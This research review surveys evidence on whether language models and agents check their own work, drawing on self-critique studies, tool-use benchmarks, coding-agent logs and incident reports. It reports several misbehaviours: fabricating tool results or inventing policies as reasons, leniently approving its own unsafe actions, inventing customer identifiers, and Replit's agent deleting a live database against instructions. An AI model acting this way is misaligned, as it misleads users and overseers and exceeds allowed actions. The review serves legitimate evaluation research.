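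- **Game of 24.** Combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24.
- **Graph coloring.** Color the points of a network so that no two connected points share a color.
- **Blocksworld.** Find a sequence of moves that produces a given arrangement of blocks.
- **Mystery Blocksworld.** Solve the same puzzle with misleading names, so that a move might read "succumb object a".

The table shows the percentage of problems solved. In the last column, GPT-4 received the same prompt up to 15 times, with no feedback, until a program found a correct answer.

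| Task | One attempt | Self-check | Program says right or wrong | Program names first error | Repeated prompt, program picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph coloring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The self-check made results worse on three of the four tasks, mainly because GPT-4 rejected its own correct answers. In graph coloring it rejected 93% of the wrong answers and 96% of the right ones, so its verdict was useless for telling them apart.

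GPT-4's criticisms were also poor. In graph coloring, it cited connections that did not exist. In one Game of 24 test where every expression was correct, it calculated a value of 24 for 81.6% of them but labeled only 79.1% as correct, so it sometimes did the arithmetic properly and still gave the wrong verdict.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters. That fits three of the four tasks, but in Blocksworld naming the first error raised the score from 60% to 87%. The results better support their broader point that most of the gain came from making many attempts and having a reliable way to recognize a correct one. Many attempts alone did not help. Choosing the most common of 15 answers gave scores of 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% on the four tasks, about the same as a single attempt.

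Each prompt contained the full problem and its rules, so the checking programs had no information that GPT-4 lacked. GPT-4 failed because it could not carry out the check accurately.

### The same self-check with and without tools

*CRITIC* (Gou, Shao and colleagues, 2023) compared self-checks with and without tools. The main model, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT, drafted an answer, then criticized and revised it for up to three rounds on factual questions and four on other tasks. With tools, its criticism drew on a Google search, the result of running a program, or a service that scores text for toxicity. Without tools, ChatGPT had to supply the evidence itself.

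On three sets of factual questions, the average score for matching the reference answer rose from 62.1 to 64.4 without search and to 69.8 with it. Text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, gained nothing without search and 5.6 points with it.

The results were different when ChatGPT wrote short programs to solve math problems. Its accuracy rose by an average of 7.0 points when it could see what happened when the program ran, and by 5.5 points when it could only reread the code. Most of the benefit therefore came without a tool, even though Gou and colleagues stress how unreliable self-checks are. An error in code is visible on the page in a way that a false date is not. However, most of the gains came from one of the three sets of problems, and on the other two, text-davinci-003 did worse after rereading its code.

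For toxicity, the researchers generated 25 continuations of each prompt and measured how often at least one was toxic. The rate fell from 19.2% to 4.0% when the scoring service judged the text, and rose to 22.3% when ChatGPT judged its own text. The comparison favors the scoring service because it also graded the final results.

### The same gap produces the error and the approval

A model that has learned the wrong year for a court decision will probably check the date against the same faulty information. A second look allows more reasoning but adds no new facts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a mathematical link between writing false statements and failing to recognize them.

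Suppose every plausible output is either valid or an error, and call the two sets V and E. The training text contains only valid outputs, with probabilities p. The model produces outputs with probabilities p̂, so its error rate when writing, err, is the total probability it gives to outputs in E.

A different task is to judge whether a given output is valid. *Discussion of Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Haupt, 2025) describes a test in which half of the items are valid outputs, drawn in the proportions of the training text, and half are errors, drawn from E with equal probability. Santosh Vempala, who helped prove the theorem, explains in a talk called *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that any language model can take this test. The model counts as approving an output if it gives that output a probability above some threshold.

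Set the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and let A be the set of outputs above it. If err_iiv is the model's error rate on this "is it valid" test, then

err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ is the difference between the probability the model gives A and the probability of A in the training text. It is small if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur.

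The proof is short. The model fails the validity test in two ways, by approving errors inside A and by rejecting valid outputs outside A. Since each half of the test has equal weight,

2 · err_iiv = |E ∩ A|/|E| + p(outside A).

The model gives every error in A a probability above 1/|E|, so the first term on the right is at most the probability that the model writes one of those errors. The second term is at most δ more than the probability that the model writes something outside A. Outputs outside A are either errors or valid, and each valid one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the valid ones have a total probability of at most |V|/|E|. The two terms therefore sum to at most err + |V|/|E| + δ, which rearranges into the result.

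For example, if a model misjudges 10% of the test items and the two correction terms are negligible, at least 20% of what it writes is wrong. An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), reached the related conclusion that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even under ideal conditions.

The theorem concerns the probabilities that a model gives to finished outputs, not a verdict that it reaches by reasoning, so it does not prove that self-checks must fail. A model can also avoid errors by abstaining, although Kalai and colleagues argue that training and testing reward guessing.

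The validity test is also easier than a real self-check. It draws errors at random from everything that could be wrong, most of which the model would never write. A self-check deals only with errors that the model assigned enough probability to write. A model could therefore do very well on the test and still approve most of its own mistakes.

### When checking is easier than answering

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. In the Game of 24, there are up to 7,680 ways to arrange four numbers, three operations and the parentheses, but checking a proposed solution takes three calculations. A program can check a graph coloring just by comparing the colors at the two ends of each connection. Much of the early optimism about self-checks was based on this difference between finding and checking. Stechly and colleagues object that the difference is irrelevant if a model mostly retrieves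 familiar patterns instead of working through the steps.

Their results support the objection for GPT-4, but whether it holds depends on the model. A model that reliably writes out each step can benefit from an easy check. This applies to checking arithmetic or code and to comparing an action with a record already in the context.

Without outside information, a model usually has no easy way to check a factual claim. It may recognize a correct name more easily than it can recall one, but it must have learned the fact to do either. For example, checking whether a paper exists takes one database query, but a model without database access may be unable to do it.

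### Models are lenient with their own output

A self-check can also fail when the model has all the knowledge it needs. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes and emails. The models rated each action in a new conversation, where it appeared in the user's message, and also in the same response that produced it or in the next turn. They often rated the same action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own.

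The bias was stronger for bad actions, so it made the ratings less informative. In a new conversation, the model rated code changes that passed their tests higher than ones that failed in about 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when the model rated its work in the next turn and to 89% when it did so in the same response. In another test, the code contained planted instructions to do something unsafe. Models were up to five times as likely to approve a change that followed those instructions if the change appeared as their own work. In a simulated company, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 after leaking them itself.

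Telling a model that it wrote something had little effect. The bias came mainly from the action's place in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model really had produced the action. A longer reasoning budget did not consistently reduce it. Having the model review its work in a new conversation is an easy remedy, but it does not supply missing facts. The planning studies already used separate prompts for checking, so this bias probably does not explain their results.

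A related bias appears when models compare several answers. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that found models prefer text they find predictable, and a model's own text is predictable to it almost by definition. They also cite a 2025 study by Tsui and colleagues in which models corrected errors from other sources but not identical errors in their own output.

A draft can also bias how a model interprets new evidence, which may be why setting the list of doubts in advance helped BlackSwan.

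### Do reasoning models do better?

Modern reasoning models often check their steps before they answer, so they are a fairer test of self-checking than GPT-4. Fan and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning on the legal questions in HalluHard without letting the models search. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed.

| Model | No reasoning | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
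| GPT-5.2 | 46.4 | 28.8 | 33.5 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | not reported | 46.2 | 44.7 | 44.8 |

Reasoning clearly helped GPT-5.2, and most of the gain came from turning it on rather than from raising the effort level. The small rise at the medium setting may be due to chance, because the claims come from only 100 conversations. GPT-5.2 did better with high effort and no search than with default effort and search (35.6%).

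GPT-5.2 improved while citing more sources. In the sampled claims, it cited 647 different sources without reasoning and 920 with high effort. Opus also cited more sources as its effort rose, from 734 to 1,073, but its failure rate hardly changed. At the same failure rate, a longer answer contains more errors.

At the default effort, reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's failure rate by 12.9 points on legal questions, about four to five points on research and coding questions, and not at all on medical guidelines. One likely reason for the difference is that many of the legal questions resemble bar exam problems, in which the model applies well-known rules to a set of facts, while reasoning about a medical guideline cannot recover a detail that the model never learned.

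These results measure reasoning as a whole. GPT-5.2 may have improved by checking its claims, by recalling more before it wrote, or by choosing safer claims.

### Hidden signs of error

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested self-correction more directly. They planted an arithmetic mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6, in a model's reasoning and let the model continue. They used three versions of DeepSeek-R1 and a small Qwen3 model, all with open weights.

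On school math problems, the DeepSeek models openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6% of cases. In 55% to 78% of cases, their reasoning ended with a wrong result, but they still gave the right final answer. Qwen3 corrected its reasoning in 42.7% of cases and gave the right answer despite wrong reasoning in another 20.1%. The same pattern appeared on unpublished problems, so memorized answers do not explain it.

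The models rarely recovered from their own mistakes in this way. When their reasoning went wrong on the same kind of problem without a planted error, they gave the right final answer only about 5% to 11% of the time. This may be because most planted errors were in problems the models could already solve, while their own errors were mostly in problems they could not. If so, tests with planted errors overstate how well a model can correct itself in ordinary use.

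The researchers also found that a simple classifier could tell runs with a planted error from normal runs almost perfectly, using the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They then used the average difference in activations between the two kinds of run to adjust the models as they worked. Strengthening this signal made the models better at finding mistakes and solving problems, and weakening it made them worse.

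So a model can hold information about an error that doesn't appear in its written reasoning. Using that information requires access to the model's internals, which companies generally don't give customers. The signal also comes from planted mistakes, so it may be less useful for catching mistakes the model makes itself.

### Judging citations and facts

As part of the GhostCite study, Xu and colleagues tested 13 models as verifiers on 100 references from published papers, half of them valid and half invalid. Each model had to say whether the title, authors, year and venue matched a real publication. On average, the models recognized 30% of the valid references and 46% of the invalid ones.

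A filter with these rates would raise the share of invalid references from 50% to 64%, because it would keep only 15 of the 50 valid references but 27 of the 50 invalid ones. Baidu's ERNIE had the highest accuracy, at 56%, but only because it rejected almost everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references. GPT-5 scored 36% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 27%.

Scores this far below 50% suggest that something about the references misled the models. Some invalid references in the published papers were famous titles with small errors. One garbled version of the *AugMix* title appeared in 16 papers. A model might match such a title to the real paper and miss the error.

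The researchers had switched on search and step-by-step reasoning, so the test does not show what models can do from memory alone. It also does not show what search can do, because some models may never have searched, as in the main experiment.

*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a benchmark called HaluCheck. For the factual part, language models altered names, numbers and other details in passages from Wikipedia and existing question sets. For the agent part, they altered records of real agent runs, for example by making the agent misreport what a tool had returned. The 14 tested models judged a balanced mix of altered and original items without outside help. An answer of "uncertain" earned half a point, so guessing would score about 50%. The table gives English results in percent.

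| Model | Altered facts | Altered agent records |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9 | 72.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.1 | 65.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.3 | 72.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.8 | 66.6 |

The best model was well above chance on facts, but the smallest Qwen model was barely above it. Locating an error was harder than noticing one. GPT-5.4 scored 71.3% on overall verdicts and 42.9% on a measure of how well it located the altered words.

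Each agent record contained the user's instructions, the tool calls and the results, so missing facts cannot explain most of the errors on these records. Qiu and colleagues attribute the errors to the difficulty of following a long series of dependent steps. On the agent records in Chinese, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 64.6% and every other model scored below 55%.

In a comparison limited to five Qwen3 models, reasoning and search both helped with altered facts. In one case, a passage connected a Samsung television service with the webOS operating system. With reasoning, the model recalled that LG makes webOS and that Samsung uses Tizen, so it already had the knowledge but had not used it. Search generally helped more than reasoning. Weaker models gained the most from search but could still perform worse than the best models without it, partly because search results can be incomplete or irrelevant.

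Models that hallucinated less in their own writing also tended to be better at locating errors in HaluCheck. This is consistent with both abilities depending on the same knowledge, as Kalai and colleagues' theorem suggests, but larger models may simply be better at both.

Two Qwen models improved on HaluCheck after training on 5,000 pairs of altered and original items, but they got worse on English text and agent records from other benchmarks.

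HaluCheck tests whether models can find errors that other models planted. Models would probably be worse at finding their own errors, because they judge their own output leniently.

### Confidence before answering

An agent could save effort by estimating whether it knows an answer and searching only when its confidence is low. For this to work, the estimates have to be well calibrated, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Even a perfectly calibrated agent that skips the search whenever its confidence is at least 90% could still get up to 10% of those answers wrong.

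Confidence estimates have to differ between questions as well as be calibrated. A model that is 70% confident about everything and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide which answers to look up.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate the probability that they knew the answer to a question before seeing any proposed answer. The estimates predicted success well on familiar kinds of question but were poorly calibrated on new ones. An agent that moves between unfamiliar tasks would have the same problem.

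HaluCheck offers newer, indirect evidence because it let models answer "uncertain". Removing the half points for that answer shows how often each model was right when it gave a definite answer. The figures are percentages for altered facts in English.

| Model | Said "uncertain" | Right when it gave a verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.6 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 55.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.9 | 81.8 |
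| GPT-5.4 | 15.8 | 75.3 |

If GPT-5.4 searched only when it was uncertain, it would look up about one passage in six and misjudge a quarter of the rest. GPT-5 Mini, a smaller and older model, gave more reliable verdicts, probably because it declined to give one more than half the time. An agent built on it would make fewer unchecked mistakes but many more searches.

Uncertainty was a much better guide when the subject did not exist. HaluCheck includes English descriptions of 500 invented people, places and things. GPT-5.4 said it was uncertain about 92% of them and, judging by its score, called the other 8% invented, so it accepted none as real. This part of the test has no real but obscure subjects for comparison, and Fan and colleagues found that models abstain less often on such subjects.

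## Do agents check when nothing forces them to?

Agents often don't check when nothing forces them to. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 models on questions that required a tool. The models failed to call it on 12% to 29% of those questions, even though the prompt included instructions on when to use one. How much an agent checks depends partly on how much it reasons. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) found that, on one set of software bugs, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed its finished changes in 13% of runs at the lowest reasoning setting and 67% at the highest. Records from deployed systems suggest a similar link, but they are harder to interpret because several things usually changed at once.

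### Unchecked claims in the simulated bank

Shi and colleagues attributed about 4% of the failures in their simulated bank to trusting what customers said, and about 23% to inefficient searches and unfounded assumptions.

In one task, the agent files a dispute over a transaction, and the bank's system replies that the dispute is under review. The customer then says that the bank has approved all the disputes and asks for the money. Many agents went ahead without looking up the dispute and disregarded the system's reply, which was already in their context.

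In another task, a customer asks which account has the highest referral bonus. Many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards and recommended several, although the bank's documents describe bonuses for other accounts too. A search or a question to the customer would have exposed the assumption.

The 4% is a share of all failures, not of all false claims. Only some of the tasks include a customer who makes a false claim, so agents may believe such customers much more than 4% of the time.

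Agents varied widely in how well they searched. With the same search tool, Claude Opus 4.5 found 57% of the documents its tasks required, while GPT-5.2 with reasoning turned off found 28%. Agents skip approvals as well as searches. In *Bank-World* (2026), which has 50 tasks in two other simulated banks, some agents made payments while approval was still pending.

### Answering without the tool

Soni's questions cover finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For 750 of them, the tool returns an invented value that differs from the one a model has probably memorized, so the answer shows whether the model used the tool. Another 250 questions need no tool. The table gives results in percent for six of the models on the 750 questions.

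| Model | Skipped the tool | Ignored its result | Added invented data | Used it properly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 11.8 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 86.3 |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 14.2 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 79.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 79.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 17.5 | 4.3 | 2.4 | 75.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.5 | 5.1 | 1.1 | 65.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.6 | 30.4 | 1.6 | 47.3 |

Skipping the tool was the most common failure for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Soni also counts a call that the software could not execute as a skip, so some of these cases were failed attempts.

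A model that often calls tools may still fail to call them when it should. Llama 3.1 8B called a tool on 98% of the questions that needed none, yet skipped about a fifth of the calls it needed. Apart from the two Llama models, no model made an unnecessary call on more than 1.6% of the questions.

How often models ignore a tool's result depends heavily on the test. Qwen2.5-72B did so on 2% of Soni's questions, but in *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs* (2026), the same model favored its memory in 37% of cases where memory and tool disagreed.

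### Needing a tool and calling it

Strong models can answer some questions from memory that weaker ones have to look up. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (Cheng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines the need for a tool separately for each model. Four small open-weight models answered every question ten times without tools. If a model got any of the ten answers wrong, the tool counted as necessary for that model and question. The models could then use a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions.

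The table uses their counts. "Missed" is the percentage of tool-requiring questions on which the model did not call the tool, and "needless" is the percentage of other questions on which it did.

| Model | Arithmetic, missed | Arithmetic, needless | Facts, missed | Facts, needless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 45 | 68 | 18 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70 | 15 | 60 | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74 | 14 | 57 | 21 |
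| Llama 3.2 3B | 75 | 31 | 74 | 17 |

On factual questions, every model skipped more than half of the searches it needed. The definition of need is strict, since a model that is right nine times out of ten without searching still counts as needing to search, so skipping the search was sometimes reasonable. The models also made many calls they didn't need, so reluctance to use tools doesn't by itself explain the missed searches.

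Cheng and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the models' activations, and these could often predict whether a model needed a tool, especially for arithmetic. They compared the predictions with what the models did and found that most of the errors arose after the need was already represented in the activations. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) found a similar signal in six models. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, its classifier ranked them correctly 89% to 96% of the time, which was better than the models' written reasoning.

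This may not show that the model "knows" its own limits. Sums with more digits are harder, so a classifier could succeed just by detecting how long the numbers are.

### Results that no tool returned

An agent can also report a tool's result without running the tool. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 agents, built on older models, that worked with simulated calendars, weather services, medical records and shops. Depending on the model, the agent reported a tool result in 0% to 42.5% of runs even though it had not used any tool.

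The software around the models caused much of this. It let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same output, then accepted the answer without running the call. Stopping the model as soon as it has written a call would prevent this.

Such answers can look convincing. Gurram also had people grade a sample of runs using only a description of each task. Of the 85 runs in the sample that a program could check, the graders accepted eight in which the agent described a plausible result without running any tool.

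Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, studied a different problem, in which the tool runs but returns nothing usable. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for facts such as an account balance, forced it to call a tool, and gave it a bad result every time. In 14.1% of 688 tests, the model either stated a value that the result didn't support or declined to answer and gave a false reason, such as a policy that did not exist.

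The outcome depended almost entirely on whether the software labeled the failure as an error. When the software did, the model always reported the failure honestly. The table shows what happened when the software marked the failed call as successful.

| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| A "redacted" placeholder in place of the value | 45.3% |
| Garbled text in place of the value | 23.3% |
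| Outdated or unavailable data | 18.6% |
| Data without the necessary field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |

Some of these answers are more misleading than others. Sethi and colleagues count an answer as a fabrication whether it gives the garbled text as the balance, which a customer would notice, or a plausible sum like $4,182.30, which a customer might believe.

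The findings suggest a simple fix, which is to have software outside the model inspect each result and turn unusable ones into explicit errors. The model would then probably report many more of them honestly.

### Do coding agents that look first do better?

Coding agents leave detailed logs, so researchers can compare how the agents work with how often they succeed. Mehtiyev and Assunção found a link between testing and success, and also found that agents that gathered context before editing fixed more bugs.

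Two agents ran on the same software and faced the same one-line bug. Claude 4 Sonnet browsed the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and ran several checks, and its fix worked. GPT-4 found the right file but edited it many times, introduced 28 syntax errors and never ran the project's tests. The two agents took almost the same number of steps, 37 and 36.

But Claude 4 Sonnet is a much stronger model than GPT-4, and might have solved the bug even with less care. Across the study, the choice of model was the main influence on both behavior and success. Earlier work has the same weakness. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) notes that writing tests early is also associated with success, but that one widely cited comparison changed both the model and the surrounding software.

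Task difficulty can make checking look harmful. This is probably a smaller problem when comparing different agents, because Mehtiyev and Assunção found that each agent took much the same approach regardless of the task.

Agents can also find the right code and still fail to fix the bug. On 12 bugs that needed only a small fix but that none of the 19 agents solved, the best agent found the correct file every time and edited it in ten cases. It failed because it did not understand how the parts of the program fit together.

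Badertdinov and Golubev provide a better-controlled comparison, drawn from a collection of 143,209 runs. They had Claude Opus 4.8 work on the same 110 tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding program, and changed only the reasoning setting.

| Reasoning setting | Actions per run | File reads per file change |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.3 | 1.17 |
| Medium | 35.5 | 1.35 |
| High | 39.8 | 1.40 |
| Extra high | 54.4 | 1.64 |

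The last column is calculated from the reported shares of actions. Most of the extra actions went to exploring and reading code. The share of runs in which the model reviewed its changes after the last edit also rose, from 13% to 67%. The model and the tasks stayed the same, so neither a better model nor harder tasks can explain this.

The extra checking does not necessarily produce more correct fixes. Badertdinov and Golubev also compared 60 pairs of agents that used the same software and solved nearly the same share of bugs. Every pair differed on at least two of six measures of behavior, such as how much the agents explored or how often they ran tests. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026) therefore calls for experiments that change an agent's prompts or testing strategy.

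### One developer's Claude Code logs

The best-known evidence from ordinary use comes from a programmer who complained that Claude Code had become careless. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) covers 234,760 tool calls from 6,852 session files. Claude produced the analysis from the programmer's logs.

| Period in 2026 | File reads per edit | Edits to files not recently read |
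|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 | 6.6 | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 | 2.8 | 24.2% |
| March 8 to 23 | 2.0 | 33.7% |

When the agent skipped the read, it sometimes inserted new code between a function and the comment describing it, because it didn't know where the comment ended.

According to the analysis, the cause was that the model reasoned less. Boris Cherny, whom Fortune (2026) identifies as the head of Claude Code, replied online as bcherny. He said that one change the analysis focused on hid the model's reasoning but did not reduce it. But he confirmed that Claude Opus 4.6 began deciding how long to reason on February 9 and that the default effort level dropped to medium on March 3.

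Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* later called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff", and the company reversed it on April 7. The update also reported a bug, introduced on March 26, that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions and made it forgetful. Neither response discussed how often the agent read files before editing them.

The lower default effort probably explains little of the drop in reads per edit. The ratio fell from 5.2 in the week of February 9 to 2.8 the following week, well before the default changed. In Badertdinov and Golubev's tests, moving from high to medium effort lowered the ratio only from 1.40 to 1.35, although they used a later Claude model.

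The February 9 change fits the timing better, but the programmer's work changed too. The percentages imply about 1,200 edits in the first period and more than 14,000 in each of the other two. By March the programmer had gone from running a few simultaneous sessions on two parts of one project to running ten or more across ten projects. Different projects may require different amounts of reading, so it is impossible to tell from the logs whether the agent changed or its work did.

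After a later complaint, bcherny read five transcripts from a user whose settings requested high effort throughout. Claude had not reasoned in the turns where it invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages, and the turns with long reasoning were correct. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes the same pattern in an experiment, where a coordinating model without reasoning often settled on a plausible guess without looking it up. The five transcripts were submitted because of errors, so they can't show how often turns without reasoning go well.

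### A shop that had to look up its prices

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of an experiment in which an agent called Claudius runs a small shop in the company's offices. In the first phase, when employees requested a new product, Claudius tended to quote a low price and an unrealistically early delivery date. For the second phase, Anthropic told it to check both with its research tools before answering. Its prices went up and its delivery estimates got longer, but both became more realistic.

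Anthropic considers such procedures among its most effective changes, and money-losing weeks became rare. However, the company also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with newer models, gave Claudius a web browser, and made its inventory system show what each item had cost. Employees grew tired of pressing it for discounts as well, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from checking.

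Claudius still accepted claims that no procedure required it to check. When the shop held a vote to name a new manager agent, one employee said that their entire part of the company had voted for a certain name. Claudius believed this without evidence and eventually announced that a member of staff was the new chief executive.

The manager was not much of a check either. It ran on the same model as Claudius and approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

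### A deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was using the agent to build an app. Lemkin had told it not to make any changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly confirmed the deletion and said it should never have been possible.

By Lemkin's account, the agent said it had deleted the data after seeing empty query results. It also told him the data could not be restored, but he tried and succeeded. The second mistake is the clearer example of an unchecked assumption, because the explanation for the deletion came from the agent itself, and models can be wrong about why they did something.

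The incident shows that an agent could destroy live data under the safeguards Replit had at the time. The company then added a missing safeguard by separating the databases that agents use during development from live ones. But the incident can't show how often agents delete data, or whether Replit's agent was worse than others. People publicize disasters, but they usually don't report sessions in which an agent skipped a check without causing harm, or avoided a disaster by checking.

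### Prompts and training that increase checking

Prompts work better when they give the model an acceptable alternative to answering. After testing several instructions, Sethi and colleagues had the model begin each answer with a line stating whether the tool had returned a usable value. This cut dishonest answers from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to verify the result, without asking for the line, cut them only to 6.5%.

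Adding the line to the standard prompts of three popular agent-building kits also helped. With CrewAI's prompt, dishonest answers fell from 28.3% to 6.1%. None of the nine kits that Sethi and colleagues inspected had instructions for what the model should do when a tool fails. But every tool result in the experiment was bad, so the experiment does not show whether the line makes a model reject good results.

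Asking an agent for an explicit judgment may also help it decide whether to call a tool. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) cites earlier work in which this narrowed the gap between recognizing that a tool is needed and calling it.

Specific instructions also helped GPT-5-mini complete more AppWorld tasks. They made Claude Haiku 4.5 less likely to change something in the simulated bank before verifying the customer, though a gate eliminated such changes for another model. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the prompts built into coding software influence how an agent works, but less so for stronger models.

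There is less evidence on training, and it is mixed. The CLEAT project trained an agent to ask questions about most vague instructions. But *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that training models to reason better made them more likely to invent tools. Its tests gave models either no tool or an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather, so the right response was to say the necessary tool was missing. More reasoning made Opus 4.8 check its code more often, but that experiment provided the tools it needed.

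## What does checking cost, and when does it make results worse?

Checking takes extra computation and time, and it sometimes blocks correct work or leads a model to a wrong answer. When two small models reviewed each of their own actions, they used two to three times as many tokens and completed about as many tasks as they did without the reviews. In a test of nine models, search raised the share of answerable questions they got right from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the share of unanswerable questions they declined to answer from 54.7% to 47.7%. Whether a check is worthwhile depends largely on how much damage a wrong action would do.

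### The verifier tax

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) compares three agent designs across 2,970 conversations in τ-bench's simulated shop and airline, using two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. In the first design, every tool call ran immediately. In the second, the same model also acted as a planner, which chose the next step, and as a verifier, which could reject an action and give a reason. The third added the company's safety rules to the verifier's instructions.

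A completed task counted as a safe success only if the agent verified the customer before changing anything, got an explicit yes before each irreversible step, and used no invented identifiers. The table compares the first and third designs, in percent.

| Model and setting | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier | Safe success, no verifier | Safe success, verifier | Token use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
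| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, shop | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, shop | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.0 times |

Safe successes were already close to zero without the verifier, and the verifier did little to raise them. The highest rate of safe success in the study was 5.3%, from GLM-4-9B on the airline tasks with the verifier that lacked the safety rules.

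The planner accounts for some of the extra tokens because it adds a model call to each turn, so the verifier alone would use fewer tokens than the table shows.

### What happens after a block

In the shop, the verifier stopped 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals. But after a block, the agent still has to find the right action. In one airline conversation, the agent tried to change a booking before verifying the customer. The reason for the rejection identified the missing step, so the agent asked for the customer's details and completed the task successfully.

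Sah and colleagues report that agents usually failed to complete the task after a block. They succeeded about 21% of the time at best, and almost never in the shop setting. The lowest figure for GPT-OSS-20B is based on only three safety rejections. A broader count gives completion rates of 6% to 26%, depending on the model and setting.

These rates are less alarming when compared with the agents' ordinary performance. With a verifier in place, agents completed 21.3% of tasks when they had no rejections or tool errors, 18.7% when they had only rejections, and 7.7% when they had both. Most of the failures after a block were probably on tasks that these models would have failed anyway.

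Agents rarely got stuck on a single action. After a rejection, the verifier accepted the next draft more than 95% of the time. In 28 conversations it rejected three drafts in a row, and the software then let the third through to keep the conversation moving. Only one of those 28 tasks succeeded. Letting a rejected action through also defeats the purpose of the check, so a real system should hand such cases to a person.

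Agents recover slightly more often when a gate explains why it blocked a call. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested a coded gate on five Qwen models with up to 27 billion parameters, using a newer version of τ-bench. When the gate reported only that a call had not run, agents later met the missing requirement and carried out 5.5% of the blocked actions. When it also named the broken rule and gave a hint, they recovered 9.1%. Task success was 72.7% without the gate, 68.9% with bare refusals and 70.9% with explanations, which is not significantly different from the result without the gate.

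A company would partly want a low recovery rate, because some of the blocked actions were forbidden whatever the agent did first. Others needed only a small correction. Sankar and colleagues wrote a program that looked for a permitted version of each of 252 calls blocked because of a wrong value. It found one for 88 of them, typically in 2 milliseconds. Most of these corrections redirected a refund to the original payment method. The agents never received the corrections, so the experiment doesn't show how many more tasks they would have completed with them.

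### Invented identifiers

GPT-OSS-20B used an invented identifier in 93.7% of its conversations in the shop. In one run without a verifier, a customer wanted to change a delivery address but was reluctant to share personal details. The agent searched for "John Doe" with the postal code 12345, and the shop's software returned an account. Nothing checked where the name came from, so the agent passed the identity check with an invented name, and the benchmark counted the task as completed.

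The verifier would probably have allowed this search too. Its instructions are to approve any call that looks up a customer, since the agent needs such calls to identify the customer. This may explain why nearly every conversation still contained an invented identifier even though the verifier stopped 94.1% of the violations it recognized.

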